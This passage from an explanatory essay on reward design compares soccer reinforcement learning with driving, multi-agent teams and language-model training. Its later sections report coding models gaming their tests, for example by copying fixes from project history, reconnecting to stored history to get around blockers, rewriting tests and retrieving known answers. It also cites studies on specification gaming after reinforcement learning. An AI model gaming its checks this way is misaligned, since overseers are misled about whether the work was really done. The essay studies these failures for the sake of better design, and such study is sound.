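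In general, if an agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true objective does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, but the touch bonus and the checkpoint reward alter it. Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies makes other unhackable proxies possible.

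A proxy is hackable under this very strict standard even if its only flaw is that it scores some excellent behaviour badly. A learner might never come across the pair of policies that makes a proxy hackable, so, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, a hackable reward may never be hacked. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against hacking for most proxies, but it doesn't show how many will fail.

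*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which is closer to the question most designers face. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true objective under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. With a hand-written team as the reference, a bonus that slightly reduces scoring would be acceptable as long as the trained team still did better than the hand-written one.

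### Rewards that favour a crash

Autonomous driving is a useful test of whether designers of other physical systems make the same mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers and judged that 13 used reward shaping. The shaping rewards encouraged staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or keeping the steering straight, each of which is sometimes a mistake. Eight of the ten papers it examined in more detail used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated the shaping from the task reward.

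In seven of the nine papers where the comparison was possible, the reward gave a higher return for driving halfway and crashing than for leaving the car parked. This can happen if a full journey earns 100 points for progress and a crash loses 10, because crashing halfway then earns 50 − 10 = 40 and staying parked earns 0.

To test the other two rewards, they calculated how reliably a car would have to finish its journeys for driving to be worth as much as staying parked:

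G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return and p is the chance of success. If the crash penalty in the example rises from 10 to 150, a crash has a return of −100 and p is 50%, so the reward still favours driving even if the car crashes on 49% of its trips. Limiting crashes to one in 100,000 trips would require a penalty of about 10 million. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, none of the nine rewards required driving as safe as that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, though one of the nine was for a racing game.

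A beginner facing a penalty of 10 million would probably learn to stay parked, much as the OP3 robots learned to stand still when they were penalized for falling. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent driver, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves. The rising penalty resembles Bansal and colleagues' faded shaping.

In all eight papers that explained how the reward was designed, the designers had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe this as how experts usually replace a sparse objective with a more frequent reward. Trial and error can catch obvious loopholes, but it fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. A stronger learner may find a loophole that the original could not.

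The rewards for Jeon and colleagues' running humanoid and for the light-bulb robot in *Fiatlux* had similar problems. Neither task had a ball or an opponent, so the problems come from the form of the reward rather than from soccer.

### Sharing a reward, or serving separate users

Results from outside soccer only partly agree with Balch's finding that individual rewards make soccer robots crowd together. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), drones with individual rewards did better than those with a shared reward at all five task densities. The paper explains that as the number of drones grows, each one learns less about its own contribution from a shared reward. A drone's own actions may also be a fairer measure of its contribution than a soccer robot's being closest to the ball when someone scores.

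A team can nevertheless learn from a shared reward without dividing the credit among its members. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains a team of language-model agents this way. It cites earlier experiments with the video game StarCraft, in which PPO with a team reward matched methods that estimate each player's contribution. Dividing credit may therefore help when learning is slow, but not every team needs it.

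Outside soccer, the division of the reward can matter in itself. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) found that QMIX, which maximises the group's total, achieved a high total but left large inequalities between two agents. It measures equality as

E = 1 − |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂)

If one agent gets 9 and the other gets 1, E is only 0.2. A soccer coach has no reason to care if the striker scores all the goals, but two companies sharing a road or a computer would care which of them benefits.

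Identical agents can also crowd together without being trained on a bad reward. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine AI agents chose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. They received the same instructions and could not see one another's choices. Shared evidence that A was working again sometimes led all nine to choose it, so only six jobs got done. If each had chosen A with 81% probability, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. The agents in the chasing game face the same problem when neither can see who is closer to the ball.

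*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator that serves every user with teams in which each AI agent serves one user. In one task, agents share a limited computing budget. With the model Claude Opus 5, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, while coordinators achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

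These idle agents resemble the lazy teammates that a shared reward can produce, but the cause is different. The experiment used existing models that received requests from different users, and did not train them on separate rewards. Some failures came from poor communication. When agents arranged a group order or booking, one often committed to it before reading a message about a user's request. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of previously failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran the attempts without the block. A change of reward might not have prevented these early commitments.

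Having separate users also limits what a designer can do. A soccer designer can replace four individual rewards with a team reward because the players are all on one team. Users with different goals may not accept a common objective, and there may be nobody with the authority to impose one. Adding a team leader to the computing task improved results at every team size, but someone still had to set the leader's priorities.

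### Reward hacking in language models

A model learning to write software may find an easier way to pass a set of tests than writing the correct code, even though passing them seems as clear an objective as scoring a goal. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found the correct fix in a project's stored history or copied working code from another folder. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same leak in the history. As with the attacker who kicked the ball out of play, the training environment rewarded a bad solution.

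Both teams removed the leaks. But according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), models later in training found new ways around this, such as reconnecting a project to the website that stored its history. The developers improved their blocker and found by manual inspection that it had effectively eliminated the behaviour. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that a reward can seem safe until the agent becomes more capable.

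Reinforcement learning also seems to make models more likely to exploit flaws in tasks they did not train on. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after such training in eight settings. The rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170%, depending on the pair. On average, it rose by 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. Some of the models from before the training could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat.

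Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) cites two comparisons in which more capable models mostly cheated more and one that found the opposite. The US standards agency NIST also reports higher rates among more capable models, but it relies on one of the same comparisons. Some experiments deliberately make cheating easy. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) let models rewrite their own tests, and it warns that developers don't typically set up coding systems this way. But cheating also occurs on standard benchmarks. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, which judged that 63% of the model's successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer.

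The analogy with soccer shaping is close when a model collects points for extra reasoning steps. It is weaker when a model copies the answer to a coding problem, because that exploits the task reward itself, and potential-based shaping would preserve the exploit.

Language models can also carry a rewarded habit into unrelated tasks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in mentions of goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Later training on the models' own outputs could reinforce the habit, so OpenAI had to filter the training data as well as remove the reward. Fading out a shaping reward, as Bansal and colleagues did, offers less protection if examples of the unwanted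 behaviour remain in the data.

### What soccer makes easy

Soccer has an agreed score, so designers don't have to decide what a goal is, though they may disagree about goal difference and winning. Driving involves passengers, pedestrians, regulators and others, and Knox and colleagues found no established method for judging how well a reward reflects their interests. Whose interests count also matters in Pan and colleagues' insulin example, where larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but raised the cost of treatment. That result is a failure for a patient who can't afford the treatment, though possibly a success for one who can.

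Soccer also has a referee that the players do not control. A simulated striker can exploit the throw-in rule, but it normally has no action for rewriting the score. Coding agents may be able to read or change the program that grades them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that cheating was over 43 times more common in a group of tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function than in another group. The two groups also differed in difficulty and in the software around the model, so visibility may explain only part of the gap.

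Rewards are easier to test when episodes are short. If a change raises a success rate from 50% to 60%, a designer needs about 200 attempts with each version for the difference to reach twice its standard error. That is easy with 50-second simulated matches. Running the 74 scenarios in *Worse Together* once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. At that average, 400 attempts would take about 18 billion. Long episodes also delay the reward, so designers are more tempted to use shaping even though it is harder to test.

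Designers can reset a soccer simulator after a bad match with almost no effort, but nobody can reset a real epidemic or undo a fatal car crash. Designers working on epidemics or driving therefore depend more on simulators, and a mistake in the simulator can go unnoticed until it does harm. Many soccer designers find their reward weights by repeated trial and error, which in these other fields is either dangerous or only as good as the simulation.

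In soccer, unlike in most other tasks, an opponent gains by exploiting a weakness, so competition can reveal problems that the designer did not anticipate. Ordinary self-play still misses some, as Gleave and colleagues' contorted goalkeepers show. In the traffic task, no other driver gained by exposing the flaw that left the car stuck on the ramp. A designer could train an adversary to look for such failures, but would first have to define what counts as a failure. When interests conflict only partly, winning is not the right aim. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) warns that individual rewards can create unexpected social dilemmas, in which agents pursuing their own rewards leave the group worse off.

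### Is hand-written shaping a passing concern?

Better exploration, imitation and learned rewards could make hand-written shaping unnecessary. In 2016, OpenAI suggested using human demonstrations and feedback to avoid failures like the circling boat. Language models are good evidence for this view. They learn from a huge amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already solve some problems and earn a sparse reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding only correct answers worked better than adding the unrepaired reward for each step.

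But designers still add rewards. According to *Avalon-M1*, the developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave their team of agents a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay, on top of the reward for the result. Imitation has not replaced task rewards for robots, since Kong and colleagues' humanoid almost never scored without its ball rewards.

Learned rewards can fail in the same way as hand-written ones. The model that scored the reasoning steps in Gao and colleagues' work was a learned reward. In an older case that Rogero describes, a simulated claw was trained to grab a ball using human feedback rather than a written formula. It learned to hover in front of the ball instead of grabbing it, because hovering earned the observers' approval.

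Teaching a model good conduct beforehand does not reliably prevent these failures. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to follow a set of rules or values, then trained them on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and the models still learned to cheat.

These methods mainly help with stalled learning, since they make good behaviour easier to find. Shaping may therefore become less necessary for getting an agent started. But better exploration can also make loopholes easier to find, so designers will still have to check which behaviour the reward favours. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deployment. The same advice is equally sound for handwritten rewards.
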